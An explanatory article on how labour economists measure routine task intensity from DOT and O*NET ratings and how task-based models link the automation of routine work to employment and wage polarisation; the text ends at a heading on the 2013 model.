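# Routine task intensity: measuring which occupations automation replaces, and explaining wage polarisation

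## What routine work and wage polarisation mean

Routine task intensity is a score that labour economists give to occupations. It is high where most of the work follows explicit rules, as in bookkeeping or repetitive assembly, and low where the work calls for judgement, persuasion or moving about in unpredictable surroundings. Economists use the score to predict which jobs machines will take over. Many also use it to explain why pay in the middle of the American wage scale has, for long stretches since the 1980s, grown more slowly than pay at either end. Others dispute this explanation and think the squeeze on middle pay owes more to weaker unions, changes in minimum wages and other labour market rules than to computers.

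### Tasks, skills and occupations

A task is a unit of work activity that produces output, such as posting an invoice to a ledger or changing a dressing. A skill is a worker's capability to do a task. When a machine takes over a task, the worker who used to do it keeps the skill, but the skill may be worth less. An occupation is a bundle of tasks under one name in a statistical classification, and the bundle can change while the name stays the same. For instance, cash machines took over much of what bank tellers did but could not check a signature or chat with a customer, and the occupation continued with a different mix of tasks.

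Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Bookkeeping is an example. An invoice gives the amount and the supplier, the rules of double entry determine which account to debit and which to credit, and two competent bookkeepers will produce the same ledger. By contrast, a nurse might call a doctor for a patient with normal readings because of something in the patient's colour or manner, and may not be able to say what it was. The three economists quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi on this kind of knowledge: "We can know more than we can tell." Tasks that depend on it are non-routine because nobody can state the rules a program would need.

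A task is routine if it can be carried out by following explicit rules, even if people find it interesting or difficult. Truck driving and cleaning are monotonous to many who do them, but Autor and colleagues listed both as non-routine because drivers and cleaners constantly adjust to what is in front of them. Long calculations are hard for most people but entirely routine. The classification also changes as programmers learn to write rules for more tasks. In 2003, the examples of non-routine work included steering a car through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque, because no one could then write down rules for the seeing and moving involved. Employers can also make a task routine by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. If a factory delivers every windscreen to the same spot at the same angle, a task that required sight requires only a fixed sequence of movements.

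The 2003 paper classified tasks as routine or non-routine, and as manual or cognitive. Most later work uses three categories. Abstract tasks are problem-solving, managing and complex communication. Routine tasks include both clerical and assembly work. Manual tasks are only the *non-routine* physical or in-person ones, such as driving, cleaning or caring, so assembly counts as routine even though assemblers work with their hands. Routine task intensity compares an occupation's routine score with its abstract and manual scores.

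Economists usually report wage changes in log points, each a hundredth of a natural-log unit. A rise from $20 to $22 an hour is 10 per cent, or 9.5 log points, and a doubling is 69 log points. The two scales nearly agree for small changes. Log points are useful because they can be added and subtracted. A rise from $20 to $22 and a cut back to $20 are plus 9.5 and minus 9.5 log points, which sum to zero, whereas the percentage changes are plus 10 and minus 9.1. If managers' wages rise by 20 log points and clerks' by 5, the gap between them widens by exactly 15 log points.

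### The earlier account: skill-biased technological change

Before the task approach, the leading explanation of rising inequality was skill-biased technological change, the idea that new technology raises the productivity of educated workers by more than that of everyone else. The standard version, which Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy fitted to American data in 1992, has just two kinds of labour: college labour, H, and high-school labour, L. Employers can partly substitute one for the other. If each kind earns what it adds to output, the pay gap between them is

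ln(w_H / w_L) = ((σ − 1)/σ) · ln(A_H / A_L) − (1/σ) · ln(H / L)

Here w is the wage, A is the productivity that technology gives to each kind of labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers swap one kind for the other. Katz and Murphy estimated σ at about 1.4. At that value, a 10-log-point rise in the relative supply of college labour cuts the college premium by about 7 log points, and a 10-log-point rise in its relative productivity raises the premium by about 3. The premium therefore grows over time when technology pushes it up faster than the supply of new graduates pushes it down.

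This model cannot explain why wages would grow more slowly in the middle than at both the bottom and the top. Suppose each worker supplies a mixture of the two kinds of labour, with the college kind making up a larger share for more skilled workers. When the two prices change, each worker's wage change is a weighted average of the two price changes. If the college price rises faster, wage gains therefore increase steadily with skill. For the bottom and the top both to gain on the middle, there would have to be at least a third price, one that falls for something middle earners sell.

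From 1973 to 1988, American wages fanned out, with growth in real hourly pay rising along an almost straight line from the lowest wages to the highest. Between 1988 and 2004, pay in the bottom quarter of the distribution grew faster than pay in the two middle quarters, while pay in the top quarter grew fastest. According to a report by the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank that leans towards the institutional explanation, the economists who developed the two-group model acknowledged two problems for it. The gap between middle and low earners had stopped growing, and the college premium had been rising more slowly since the early 1990s. The model can account for the slower rise in the premium, since A_H / A_L may have grown less quickly. It is much harder for the model to explain why the upper half of the distribution kept spreading while the lower half did not.

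Autor and colleagues objected for a different reason. "Skill-biased" named a correlation, that firms that bought computers employed more graduates, but didn't explain what computers do that makes graduates worth more. They argued that computers carry out routine tasks, and so replace the people who used to do them, while making problem-solving and complex communication more productive. This allows for the missing third price, because much routine work was done in offices and factories that paid middling wages.

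### American occupations from 1980 to 2005

The best-known summary of what happened next comes from David Autor and David Dorn's *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013). The paper divides all American work into six broad groups, listed here from highest to lowest average pay.

| Occupation group | Share of employment, 1980 (%) | Share, 2005 (%) | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
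| Managers, professionals, technicians, finance, public safety | 31.6 | 40.9 | +9.3 |
| Production and craft | 4.8 | 3.0 | −1.8 |
| Transport, construction, mechanics, mining, farming | 21.6 | 18.2 | −3.4 |
| Machine operators and assemblers | 9.9 | 4.6 | −5.3 |
| Clerical and retail sales | 22.2 | 20.4 | −1.8 |
| Service occupations | 9.9 | 12.9 | +3.0 |

Only the top and bottom rows grew. Service occupations here are jobs that assist or care for people, such as food service, cleaning, security and home health care, not professional services like law or accounting. Machine operators lost more than half their share. The clerical row combines typists and filing clerks with shop assistants, so its fall, which is smaller than one might expect, could mask a sharper fall among office clerks. The managerial and service groups each grew by roughly 30 per cent of their starting size, but the managerial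 group gained three times as many percentage points, so most of the share lost by the middle went to the top.

Wages rose at the bottom too. Autor and Dorn found that real wages in service occupations grew by an average of 6.4 per cent a decade, or roughly 16 log points over the whole period, well ahead of other low-skilled work such as machine operation. Managers' and professionals' wages moved further ahead of everyone else's. The service result caught economists' attention because employment and wages rising together usually means that demand has risen, and the two-group model gives no reason to expect rising demand for cleaners and care workers relative to machine operators.

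### Two kinds of polarisation

Employment polarisation is growth in the employment shares of high-paid and low-paid occupations at the expense of middle-paid ones. Wage polarisation is faster wage growth at the top and bottom than in the middle. Neither implies the other, though people often conflate them.

Employment polarisation does not necessarily bring wage polarisation. When machines replace clerks and assemblers, some of those workers look for jobs in cleaning, catering or care, and the extra supply of labour pushes down pay there. Growing numbers of high earners may meanwhile buy more meals out and more childcare, which pushes pay up. Hunt and Nunn (2019), in *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, point out that the two forces together raise low-paid employment for certain but can move low pay in either direction. They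 also note that economists define employment polarisation differently. Some require the low-paid share of employment to grow, while others require only that the middle grow more slowly than both ends.

In Canada, employment polarised but wages did not. Green and Sand (2013), in *Has the Canadian Labour Market Polarized?*, used census and labour-force data going back to 1971 and found that, from 1981, employment grew faster in high-paid and low-paid occupations than in middle-paid ones. Up to 2005, however, wages in high-paid occupations rose relative to those in middle-paid ones, and wages in middle-paid occupations rose relative to those in low-paid ones. This is the older pattern of wages spreading apart across the whole range, and it occurred in a country with access to the same computers as the United States. One case can't settle what drives wages, but it shows that employment polarisation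 doesn't by itself imply wage polarisation.

Even in the United States, the evidence on wages is weaker than the evidence on employment. *Has Job Polarization Squeezed the Middle Class?* (Boehm 2012) treated the link between the two as an open question, and observed that in several datasets average pay in middle-skill occupations had not fallen relative to average pay in low-skill ones. This could mean that routine work kept its value, or equally that selection held up the average because the less able clerks and machinists left and the better-paid ones remained.

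Employment polarisation is also not permanent. Its dates are disputed, but Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) place the American episode between 2000 and 2016, followed by a general shift towards more skilled work. Growth in low-paid service jobs stalled in the early 2010s, which they attribute more to rising wages for lower-paid work than to automation. If they are right, pay and employment in low-paid work moved in opposite directions, whereas Autor and Dorn saw them move together. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), they report that low-paid and middle-paid occupations have both lost employment while highly paid ones have grown.

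### Two ways of plotting wage change

A chart of "wage growth across the distribution" can show changes in pay by occupation or by wage percentile. For the first kind, an economist ranks occupations by their average pay in a starting year and plots how much each occupation's average has changed since. For the second, the economist ignores occupations, ranks workers by hourly pay in each year, and plots how much the wage at each percentile changed between the first year and the last. The 10th percentile, for example, is the wage that a tenth of workers earn less than. Both charts run from low pay on the left to high pay on the right, and both can be U-shaped, but they measure different things.

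Wage inequality can rise even when the average wage in each occupation stays the same. In an invented example, a firm has two cleaners, who earn $8 and $16 an hour, and two clerks, who earn $14 and $22. Some years later, the cleaners earn $6 and $18 and the clerks $12 and $24. The average is still $12 for cleaners and $18 for clerks, so a chart of average wages by occupation would show no change. Yet among the four workers, the two lowest wages have each fallen by $2 and the two highest have each risen by $2. The better-paid cleaner also earned more than the worse-paid clerk from the start, so the two lowest-paid workers were never both in the lower-paid occupation.

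Hunt and Nunn calculated that 86 per cent of the rise in American wage inequality from 1973 to 2018, measured by the variance of log hourly wages, took place within detailed occupations. In 1983 only three of the 330 occupations in their data had average pay at or below the 10th percentile of individual wages, and only five were below the 20th. Middle earners were spread very evenly over occupations ranked by average pay. At the low-paid end of the occupational chart, the typical worker therefore earns a good deal more than the poorest-paid tenth of the workforce.

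Automation may explain more than the remaining 14 per cent, because machines change the work done within occupations as well as the numbers employed in them. Autor and colleagues attributed almost half of the estimated effect of task shifts on demand for college labour to changes within nominally identical occupations. Two people with the same job title may do quite different amounts of routine work, so a new machine could make their pay diverge without either of them changing occupation. Still, the 86 per cent means that anyone using occupational averages to explain individual wage inequality needs an additional argument about what happens within occupations.

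Neither chart follows the same people over time. The worker at the 10th percentile in 2005 is usually not the one who was there in 1980, and an occupation's average pay can change because workers enter or leave it, as well as because their pay changes.

The two main explanations of these patterns differ on what determines wages. In the task view, supply and demand set a price for each kind of task. Workers' pay depends on the prices of the tasks they do best, and those prices fall when machines can do the same tasks more cheaply. In the institutional view, pay also depends on how employers and workers divide a firm's earnings, which is influenced by unions, minimum wages, regulation and anything else that affects their bargaining power.

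## How routine intensity is calculated from occupational surveys

To test the task view, economists need to know how routine each occupation is. Most start from ratings that the US Labor Department collected to match job seekers with vacancies. They pick a few of the ratings, average them within each census occupation, and combine them into one score. Every step involves choices, some of which move an occupation far up or down the ranking.

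### The Dictionary of Occupational Titles

The Labor Department first published the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT) in 1939 to help public employment offices classify job seekers. It issued new versions in 1949, 1965, 1977 and 1991 but barely changed the structure. Examiners visited workplaces, watched people work and rated the jobs by following a departmental handbook. The ratings cover more than 12,000 narrowly defined jobs on 44 dimensions, including training time, physical demands, and required aptitudes and temperament.

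An outside examiner with a handbook can rate a filing clerk and a lathe operator by the same standard, which neither worker could easily do. The DOT also covers jobs as they were before most offices had computers. Autor and colleagues thought it the best record of how the requirements of detailed American occupations had changed over time, but they acknowledged that the examiners had sampled some occupations thinly, particularly in services, that the definitions were imprecise, and that some important skills were missing. The thin sampling of services is a problem for research on polarisation because the low-paid jobs that grew were mostly service jobs.

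### Choosing five variables

None of the 44 dimensions measures whether a program could do the work, so the three economists used five variables as stand-ins. To choose them, they read the DOT's definitions, checked which occupations scored high on each dimension in 1970, and looked through the handbook's examples.

| DOT variable | What examiners rated | Examples in the handbook | Kind of task it stands for |
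|---|---|---|---|
| Set limits, tolerances or standards | Adaptability to work that must meet precise limits | Running a billing machine; checking bottle dimensions with gauges; verifying voter lists | Routine cognitive |
| Finger dexterity | Ability to handle small objects quickly or accurately | Attaching hands to watch faces; packing eggs and fruit; baking from recipes | Routine manual |
| Direction, control and planning | Adaptability to taking responsibility for an activity | Designing houses; prosecuting in court; commanding a fishing crew | Non-routine interactive |
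| Mathematics | Level of mathematical education needed | From adding two-digit numbers up to analysing aerodynamic systems | Non-routine analytic |
| Eye-hand-foot coordination | Ability to move hand and foot together in response to what one sees | From tending an eyelet machine, through driving a bus, up to gymnastics | Non-routine manual |

Verifying a voter list against the official register and checking a bottle with a gauge both involve following a rule. However, the variable measures the need for precision, and economists disagree about how good a proxy that is for rule-following.

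The variables also differ in how finely they measure. Mathematics and coordination have several levels, but examiners marked "set limits" and "direction, control and planning" only as present or absent. An occupation's average score on "set limits" therefore reflects the fraction of its workers whose detailed job received the mark, not how exacting the work in those jobs was.

### From 12,000 jobs to a few hundred occupations

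The census and the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind most American wage research, use only a few hundred occupation codes. To match these codes to DOT jobs, Autor and colleagues used a survey file from April 1971 in which experts had assigned a DOT job to each of 60,441 workers. They averaged the DOT ratings over the workers in each census occupation. For example, if 80 per cent of workers in an occupation hold a DOT job rated 8 for finger dexterity and the other 20 per cent hold one rated 3, the occupation's rating is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.

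The file contained 411 census occupations and 3,886 DOT jobs, an average of between nine and ten jobs per occupation. About two-thirds of the jobs in the DOT were not in the file, so they don't affect the scores. The economists averaged separately for men and women because they often held different DOT jobs within the same census occupation. In 1980 the Census Bureau changed its codes so much that no conversion table would work. For later years the economists had to use another file, covering 122,141 people whose records carried both the old and new codes.

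Many researchers have adopted the scores because averaging makes them usable with any survey that records occupation. But averaging also gives every worker of the same sex in an occupation the same score, regardless of the tasks each one does. This is a serious limitation for studying wages, because Hunt and Nunn found that most of the rise in American inequality took place within detailed occupations.

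### Ranks in the 1960 distribution

The DOT ratings have no natural unit. A job rated 4 for coordination needs more of it than a job rated 2, but not necessarily twice as much, and the step from 2 to 4 may not equal the step from 4 to 6. Autor and colleagues therefore replaced the ratings with ranks. They divided the 1960 workforce into 1,120 cells, one for each combination of 140 industries, four education levels and two sexes, and ranked the cells on each variable, giving larger cells more weight. The result is a centile, a position from 0 to 100 in the 1960 distribution. They chose 1960 because few employers had computers then.

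Each variable is constructed to average 50 in 1960. The average for routine cognitive work was 44.4 in 1998, so the average worker had moved from the middle of the 1960 ranking to a little below it. Because the scores are based on rankings, they do not measure the share of time people spent on routine work or how much the amount of it changed. The five scores also have no fixed total, and their overall average rose from 50 in 1960 to 52.5 in 1980, then fell to 51.2 in 1998.

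Ranks require no assumption about the distance between ratings, but they don't show how much the work itself changed. They also can't show that a job is more extreme than any in 1960, although this affected at most 4 per cent of the distribution of any task in any year. An earlier version of the paper used the raw ratings and reached qualitatively identical results.

The choice of variables made more difference, at least for the years before computers. The DOT has a variable for adaptability to repetitive work, which sounds closer to routine work than either variable the economists chose. They used it only in a check, where they replaced each single variable with a composite of four. The composite for routine cognitive work combined set limits with repetitive work, colour discrimination and vocational preparation. The one for routine manual work combined finger dexterity with manual dexterity,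 motor coordination and form perception. They set the weights using principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variables' shared variation as possible.

The table shows how routine cognitive work changed within industries under each version.

| Period | Single variable (centiles per decade) | Composite of four (centiles per decade) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–70 | +1.06 | −1.35 |
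| 1970–80 | −0.47 | −0.35 |
| 1980–90 | −2.07 | −1.28 |
| 1990–98 | −3.57 | −2.41 |

In both versions, routine cognitive work fell after 1970, and fell faster each decade. The results differ for the 1960s. With the single variable, routine cognitive work was growing then, so the arrival of computers coincides with a reversal from growth to decline. With the composite, it was already declining, and faster than in the 1970s. The evidence is much stronger for the acceleration after 1980 than for a change in the trend's direction.

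### Fixed scores and changing jobs

A researcher can hold each occupation's scores fixed, so that the national average changes only when workers move between occupations, or can let the scores change as the jobs do. The DOT allows the second approach only for 1977 to 1991. For the 1991 revision, analysts looked for the jobs that had changed most, and reviewed, updated or added 2,452 jobs. They also combined 136 titles and deleted 75. Autor and colleagues assumed that any job the analysts left alone had not changed, which probably understates the total change. Weighted by employment, 73 per cent of the jobs they could match had been updated.

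Between 1980 and 1998, moves between occupations lowered routine cognitive work by 4.3 centiles per decade, and changes inside occupations lowered it by a further 2.8. Fixed scores would have missed about two-fifths of the fall. For routine manual work, moves between occupations lowered the measure by 2.8 centiles per decade, while changes inside occupations raised it by 0.7, so fixed scores would have overstated the fall. Fixed scores are simpler to interpret because the whole change comes from counts of workers, but they can either understate or overstate it.

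### The routine task intensity formula

The closest the 2003 paper comes to a single index of routineness is a measure for industries. Autor and colleagues rescaled the five variables to have the same mean and variance, then calculated the sum of the two routine ones as a percentage of the sum of all five. The average was 40 percent, as expected with two routine variables out of five, and the standard deviation was 5 percentage points.

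Ten years later, Autor and Dorn defined the index for occupations that most researchers now mean by routine task intensity, or RTI. They reduced the five variables to three scores, each from 0 to 10. The routine score, R, is the average of set limits and finger dexterity. The abstract score, A, is the average of direction, control and planning and mathematics. The manual score, M, is eye-hand-foot coordination alone. For each occupation,

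RTI = ln(R) − ln(M) − ln(A)

The index equals ln(R / (M × A)), so it rises with the routine score and falls with the manual and abstract scores. The scores come from the 1977 DOT and stay fixed. The five rows below use invented scores.

| Routine | Manual | Abstract | RTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | −0.29 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 2 | 3.40 |

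In the top row, ln 6 is 1.79, ln 1 is zero and ln 2 is 0.69, so the RTI is 1.79 − 0 − 0.69 = 1.10. The occupation in the next row has the same routine and abstract scores, but its manual score is 4 instead of 1. Subtracting ln 4, or 1.39, lowers the RTI to −0.29, which makes this occupation slightly non-routine, while the first is clearly routine. An occupation can therefore have a high routine score and a low RTI if it also requires a lot of coordination.

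All three scores in the fourth row are double those in the third, so the mix of tasks is the same, yet the fourth row's RTI is 0.69 lower. Doubling the scores adds ln 2 through the routine term but subtracts it twice, through the manual and abstract terms. Occupations that score high on all three tasks therefore get a lower RTI. Giving the manual and abstract terms half weight each would remove this effect, and both rows would then have an RTI of 1.04.

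The occupation in the last row involves almost no manual work. Cutting the manual score from 1 to 0.1 adds 2.30 to the index, as much as raising the routine score from 1 to 10. An examiner might hardly notice the difference between a job that needs very little foot coordination and one that needs practically none, yet that difference can change the index more than moving across the entire routine scale. The index is undefined when the manual score is zero, because zero has no logarithm.

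To deal with this, Autor and Dorn assigned the 5 per cent of workers with the lowest manual scores the score at the 5th percentile, and did the same for abstract scores. If this floor were 0.2, the occupation in the last row would have an RTI of 2.71 instead of 3.40. The floor prevents RTI from growing without limit as a score approaches zero, but a low manual score still raises RTI substantially. For example, a desk-bound analyst with scores of 3 for routine, 0.2 for manual and 8 for abstract work would have an RTI of 0.63. A machine operator with scores of 6, 3 and 2 would have an RTI of zero, despite having twice the analyst's routine score and a quarter of the abstract score.

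Taking logarithms also assumes that the ratings are true quantities, so that a routine score of 6 counts as three times a score of 2. Centiles avoided this assumption, which Autor and colleagues had said in 2003 that nobody could make with confidence. The advantage of the index is that it is a single number that anyone can compute from published scores. Multiplying any one scale by a constant also shifts every occupation's index equally, so it does not change their ranking, apart from rounding.

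### Which occupations score highest and lowest

Autor and Dorn's ranking puts these occupations at the two ends.

| Highest RTI | Lowest RTI |
|---|---|
| Butchers and meat cutters | Bus drivers |
| Secretaries and stenographers | Taxi drivers and chauffeurs |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | Waiters and waitresses |
| Bank tellers | Truck and delivery drivers |
| File clerks | Door-to-door and street sellers |
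| Cashiers | Carpenters |
| Typists | Telecom and line installers |
| Pharmacists | Housekeepers and cleaners |
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | Health and nursing aides |
| Postal clerks | Electricians |

Most of the occupations in the left-hand column are expected, except butchers and pharmacists. Typists, file clerks, bank tellers and bookkeepers are the standard examples of people whose work computers took over. Butchers and pharmacists both need quick fingers, and both work to set standards, especially pharmacists. Neither uses hands and feet together very much, so the manual term lowers their scores only slightly. A pharmacist's training in mathematics should lower the index through the abstract term, but evidently not by enough to keep pharmacists out of this column.

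The right-hand column contains no managers, lawyers or scientists. Occupations reach the very bottom of the ranking mainly through high manual scores, as bus and truck drivers do. Professionals have high abstract scores, but they work at desks, and their low manual scores push their RTI back up. The index is therefore not a scale from routine clerical work to creative thinking. Its low end includes both well-paid and badly paid work, as a theory of polarisation requires, so researchers can't tell from RTI alone which of the two an occupation is.

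To see where routine work falls on the pay scale, Autor and Dorn ranked occupations by their average wage in 1980, which they used as a measure of skill, and divided the ranking into percentiles. Routine occupations were most common near the 30th percentile. They were less common at the bottom, where many jobs involve cleaning, serving or caring, and much less common at the top. The "middle" jobs that automation is thought to have displaced are therefore concentrated well below the median occupation. If falling demand for routine tasks were the only cause of wage changes, we would expect wage growth to be weakest in the lower middle of the ranking rather than at the median.

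### The routine employment share of an area

To compare places, Autor and Dorn needed a score for local labour markets. They called an occupation routine if its RTI was in the top third, weighting occupations by employment in 1980. They then calculated, for each area,

routine employment share = workers in routine occupations / all workers

The areas are commuting zones, groups of counties within which most residents live and work. If a zone has 100,000 workers and 38,000 of them are in routine occupations, its share is 0.38. The national average in 1980 is about one-third because of how the cut-off is defined, so saying that a third of American jobs were routine only restates the definition. The useful comparisons are between areas, where this zone is about five percentage points above average, and over time, as an area's share changes after 1980 with the list of occupations held fixed.

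A practical advantage of the cut-off is that small errors in very low task scores rarely change an occupation's classification. If the cut-off is 1.5, a payroll clerk with a near-zero manual score counts as routine whether that score gives an RTI of 3 or 5. The drawback is that the share ignores every difference between occupations on the same side of the cut-off. Suppose half the workers in one town have an RTI of 3 and half have −1, while everybody in another town has an RTI of 1. Average RTI is 1 in both towns, but the routine employment share is 0.5 in the first and zero in the second. The share suits a theory in which machines take over some occupations and leave others alone better than one in which they take over a little of almost every job.

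### The O*NET composites

The Labor Department replaced the DOT with a database called O*NET in 1998. By mid-2009 O*NET had about 1,000 occupations and 400 rating scales, many times more than anyone could use in one study. Workers fill in questionnaires about what they do and their working conditions, and trained analysts rate the abilities each occupation needs.

The most widely used measures built from O*NET come from *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011), a review by Daron Acemoglu and David Autor that groups 16 O*NET items into five composites.

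| Composite | O*NET items |
|---|---|
| Non-routine cognitive, analytical | Analysing data or information; thinking creatively; interpreting information for others |
| Non-routine cognitive, interpersonal | Establishing and maintaining personal relationships; guiding, directing and motivating subordinates; coaching or developing others |
| Routine cognitive | Importance of repeating the same tasks; importance of being exact or accurate; structured rather than unstructured work |
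| Routine manual | Pace set by the speed of equipment; controlling machines and processes; time spent making repetitive motions |
| Non-routine manual, physical | Operating vehicles or mechanised equipment; time spent using the hands to handle, control or feel objects; manual dexterity; spatial orientation |

The item on structured work needs reversing, since a high score in O*NET means workers are free to set their own tasks and priorities. Acemoglu and Autor standardised each item to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the workforce, added up the items in each composite, and standardised the total. Suppose an occupation is 1.5 standard deviations above average for repeating the same tasks, 0.9 above for exactness and 0.6 above for structure. These items sum to 3.0. If the sums across the workforce have a standard deviation of 2, the occupation's routine cognitive score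 is 1.5.

A composite of several items depends less on any one odd rating than a single DOT variable does, and the five composites measure clerical and factory work separately, which helps when the two fare differently. Repetition and machine pacing are also closer to everyday ideas of routine work than finger dexterity is, though a repetitive task isn't always easy to program. To get one number per occupation, researchers have to combine the composites. They usually subtract the non-routine scores from the routine ones, because standardised scores are negative for a large part of the workforce and negative numbers have no logarithm. Subtraction also avoids the problem logarithms have with scores near zero, but researchers still have to choose how much weight to give each composite.

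The two sources classify some abilities in opposite ways. Finger dexterity raises an occupation's routine score in the DOT index, whereas manual dexterity goes into one of O*NET's non-routine composites. A craft job that involves handling small parts could therefore look routine in one study and non-routine in another. Both sources, however, count exactness as routine.

O*NET's scales also do not always have a clear order. The "systems evaluation" scale, for example, uses understanding why a client dislikes a product to illustrate level 4 and evaluating the performance of a computer system to illustrate level 6. It is not obvious that the second is harder, let alone by how much. Researchers can also try many combinations of the 400 scales before choosing one, and readers seldom see the combinations they rejected.

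O*NET describes more recent work than the DOT, but Autor and colleagues judged it unsuitable for tracking changes over time. It is updated one batch of occupations at a time, and comparing it with the DOT would confuse changes in jobs with changes in the questions. Studies of the period from 1980 therefore tend to use the DOT, whose scores at least date from before most of the automation they are meant to predict.

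Researchers disagree over variables partly because they categorise tasks differently. Sebastian and Biagi (2018), in *The Routine Biased Technical Change hypothesis*, a review for the European Commission, found no common list of the main kinds of task. Some researchers contrast routine work with cognitive work. Others object that cognitive work can itself be routine, and prefer to classify each task both as routine or non-routine and as cognitive or manual, as the 2003 paper did. Others add interpersonal or service work as a further dimension. An occupation's routine score depends on the scheme as well as on the ratings, so two studies of "routine jobs" may cover different jobs.

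### American scores in European data

Europe had no equivalent of the DOT covering many countries, so European economists often used the American scores. Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons did so for 16 Western European countries in *Explaining Job Polarization* (2014). They mapped Autor and Dorn's RTI from US census codes to the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), which European labour force surveys use, and standardised it to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Office clerks scored highest, at 2.24. Managers of small enterprises scored lowest, at −1.52, just below drivers and operators of mobile plant, at −1.50. The low end therefore mixes abstract and manual work, as it does in the American ranking.

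Applying American scores to other countries makes those countries easy to compare, because an office clerk has the same RTI in Portugal as in Sweden. But it also hides any differences in the work that clerks do in the two countries. If Portuguese firms were slower to buy computers, their clerks may have kept more of the filing and typing that Swedish clerks had already given up. The scores would not reflect this difference, because they are based on what American examiners saw in American workplaces in the 1970s or earlier.

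The mapping is also coarse. Goos and colleagues used 21 occupational groups, far fewer than the several hundred in American studies. One group, machine operators and assemblers, includes both people who monitor automated lines and people who assemble parts by hand. Broad groups make the estimates less sensitive to errors in coding workers' occupations, and many European countries' surveys are too small to support much finer groups. But if machines replace the assemblers and not the people who monitor the lines, the group shrinks while its RTI stays the same, so the data show no change in how routine its work is.

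## The task view: why automating routine work should change wages

A high RTI means that a program might be able to do an occupation's work. People can end up earning more when a machine takes over their tasks, so automation doesn't have to lower anyone's pay. Starting in 2003, economists developed a series of models of how automation affects wages.

All of the models rely on a task price, which is the pay for a fixed amount of a task done at a fixed level of ability. If posting a hundred invoices without errors pays $20, a clerk who posts two hundred in the time another clerk posts one hundred earns $40 at the same task price. A worker's wage therefore depends on both the task price and the worker's ability at the task, so the wages recorded in surveys don't directly measure the prices that the models predict.

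### The 2003 model: computers that replace clerks perfectly

In the model that Autor and colleagues published in 2003, firms make a single product from routine and non-routine work:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1 − β) · L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital and L_N is non-routine labour, with all three inputs measured by work done rather than hours. Computers add to routine labour inside the bracket, so firms can swap one for the other without loss. Non-routine work takes a fixed share β of costs, and firms cannot do without it however cheap routine work becomes. Extra routine input also makes non-routine workers more productive, as when better literature searches improve a lawyer's research.

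The price of computer capital, ρ, falls steadily for reasons outside the model. No firm will pay a person more than ρ for work that a computer does for ρ. If people charged less, firms would drop the computers and compete for workers until the two prices met. So the routine task price equals ρ, and falls one for one with it. The gap between the two task prices then follows

change in ln(w_N / w_R) = −(1/β) · change in ln ρ

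where w_N and w_R are the non-routine and routine task prices. Suppose β is 0.5 and computers become 10 log points cheaper.

1. The routine task price falls by 10 log points.
2. Firms buy more routine input until the last unit is worth 10 log points less to them. At β = 0.5, the value of a unit falls by half a log point for every log point rise in the ratio of routine to non-routine input, so that ratio has to rise by 20.
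3. Non-routine workers now have 20 log points more routine input to work with, which raises the value of what they do by half as much, or 10 log points.
4. With one price down by 10 and the other up by 10, the gap has widened by 20 log points, which is 10 divided by 0.5.

Competition leaves firms no profit and the product's price is fixed, so whatever firms save on routine work goes to non-routine workers as higher pay. If non-routine work made up 80 per cent of costs instead of half, the saving would be smaller and spread over a larger wage bill. The same fall in computer prices would then raise non-routine pay by only 2.5 log points and widen the gap with routine pay by 12.5.

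Workers in the model choose whichever kind of task pays them more. For example, two clerks can each do 10 units of routine work a day. The first could instead do 9 units of non-routine work, and the second only 5. At first a unit of either kind pays $10, so both earn $100 as clerks. After the price change, a routine unit pays about $9 and a non-routine unit about $11. The first clerk switches and earns about $99. The second would earn only about $55 by switching, so he stays and earns about $90. Most of the loss falls on people who are good at routine work and not much else. Firms use more routine input, but computers supply all of the increase, and people do less routine work.

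The price of routine tasks depends only on the price of computers, so it would fall just as far if workers couldn't switch tasks. Autor and colleagues let workers switch so that the model would also explain why people leave routine jobs.

However, the price of computers does not always determine pay for routine work. The three economists noted in a footnote that routine labour was probably cheaper than computers before the computer era. As long as labour was cheaper, even a large fall in computer prices would not have changed clerks' pay.

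Perfect substitution is also hard to take literally. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) quotes William Nordhaus's estimate that the cost of a standard set of computations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand. Clerks' pay did not fall nearly as much. The model makes more sense if ρ stands for the full cost of automating the job, including programmers' pay, and if computers are good but imperfect substitutes for clerks. Autor and colleagues needed only the weaker assumption that computers replace people more easily in routine tasks than in non-routine ones.

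A bigger limitation for studying polarisation is that the model leaves out cleaners, drivers and carers, on the assumption that computers neither replaced much manual work nor made it much more productive. The model can explain why clerks fall behind managers, but not why low-paid workers might gain on clerks, because it doesn't include a low-paid group.

### Displaced clerks and the price of manual work

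*The Polarization of the U.S. Labor Market* (Autor, Katz and Kearney, 2005) added that group. Its model has three kinds of task (abstract, routine and manual), each of which takes a fixed share of spending. College graduates do only abstract work. Everyone else chooses between routine work, at which some people are better than others, and manual work, at which all are equally good. This setup reflects the researchers' view that a displaced clerk will find it easier to move down into manual work than up into management.

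When computers get cheaper, the price of routine tasks falls and the price of abstract tasks rises. The price of manual tasks can rise or fall. Suppose total output rises by 10 log points, and spending on abstract and manual work each rises by the same amount. The number of graduates is fixed, so abstract pay also rises by 10. If former clerks moving into manual work increase the supply of manual labour by 4 log points, manual pay rises by 6. If they increase it by 15, manual pay falls by 5. In both cases, middle-paid jobs lose workers and low-paid jobs gain them, so an economist could not tell from job counts alone whether cleaners were better or worse off.

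Manual pay must rise relative to the routine task price, even if both fall, because otherwise clerks would have no reason to move into manual work. Average manual wages may still fall relative to average clerical wages if the least able clerks are the ones who leave. The downward pressure on manual pay relative to abstract pay lasts only while there are clerks left to displace. Once machines do all the routine work, cheaper computers raise abstract and manual pay by the same proportion.

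### The 2013 model: what consumers will accept instead of services

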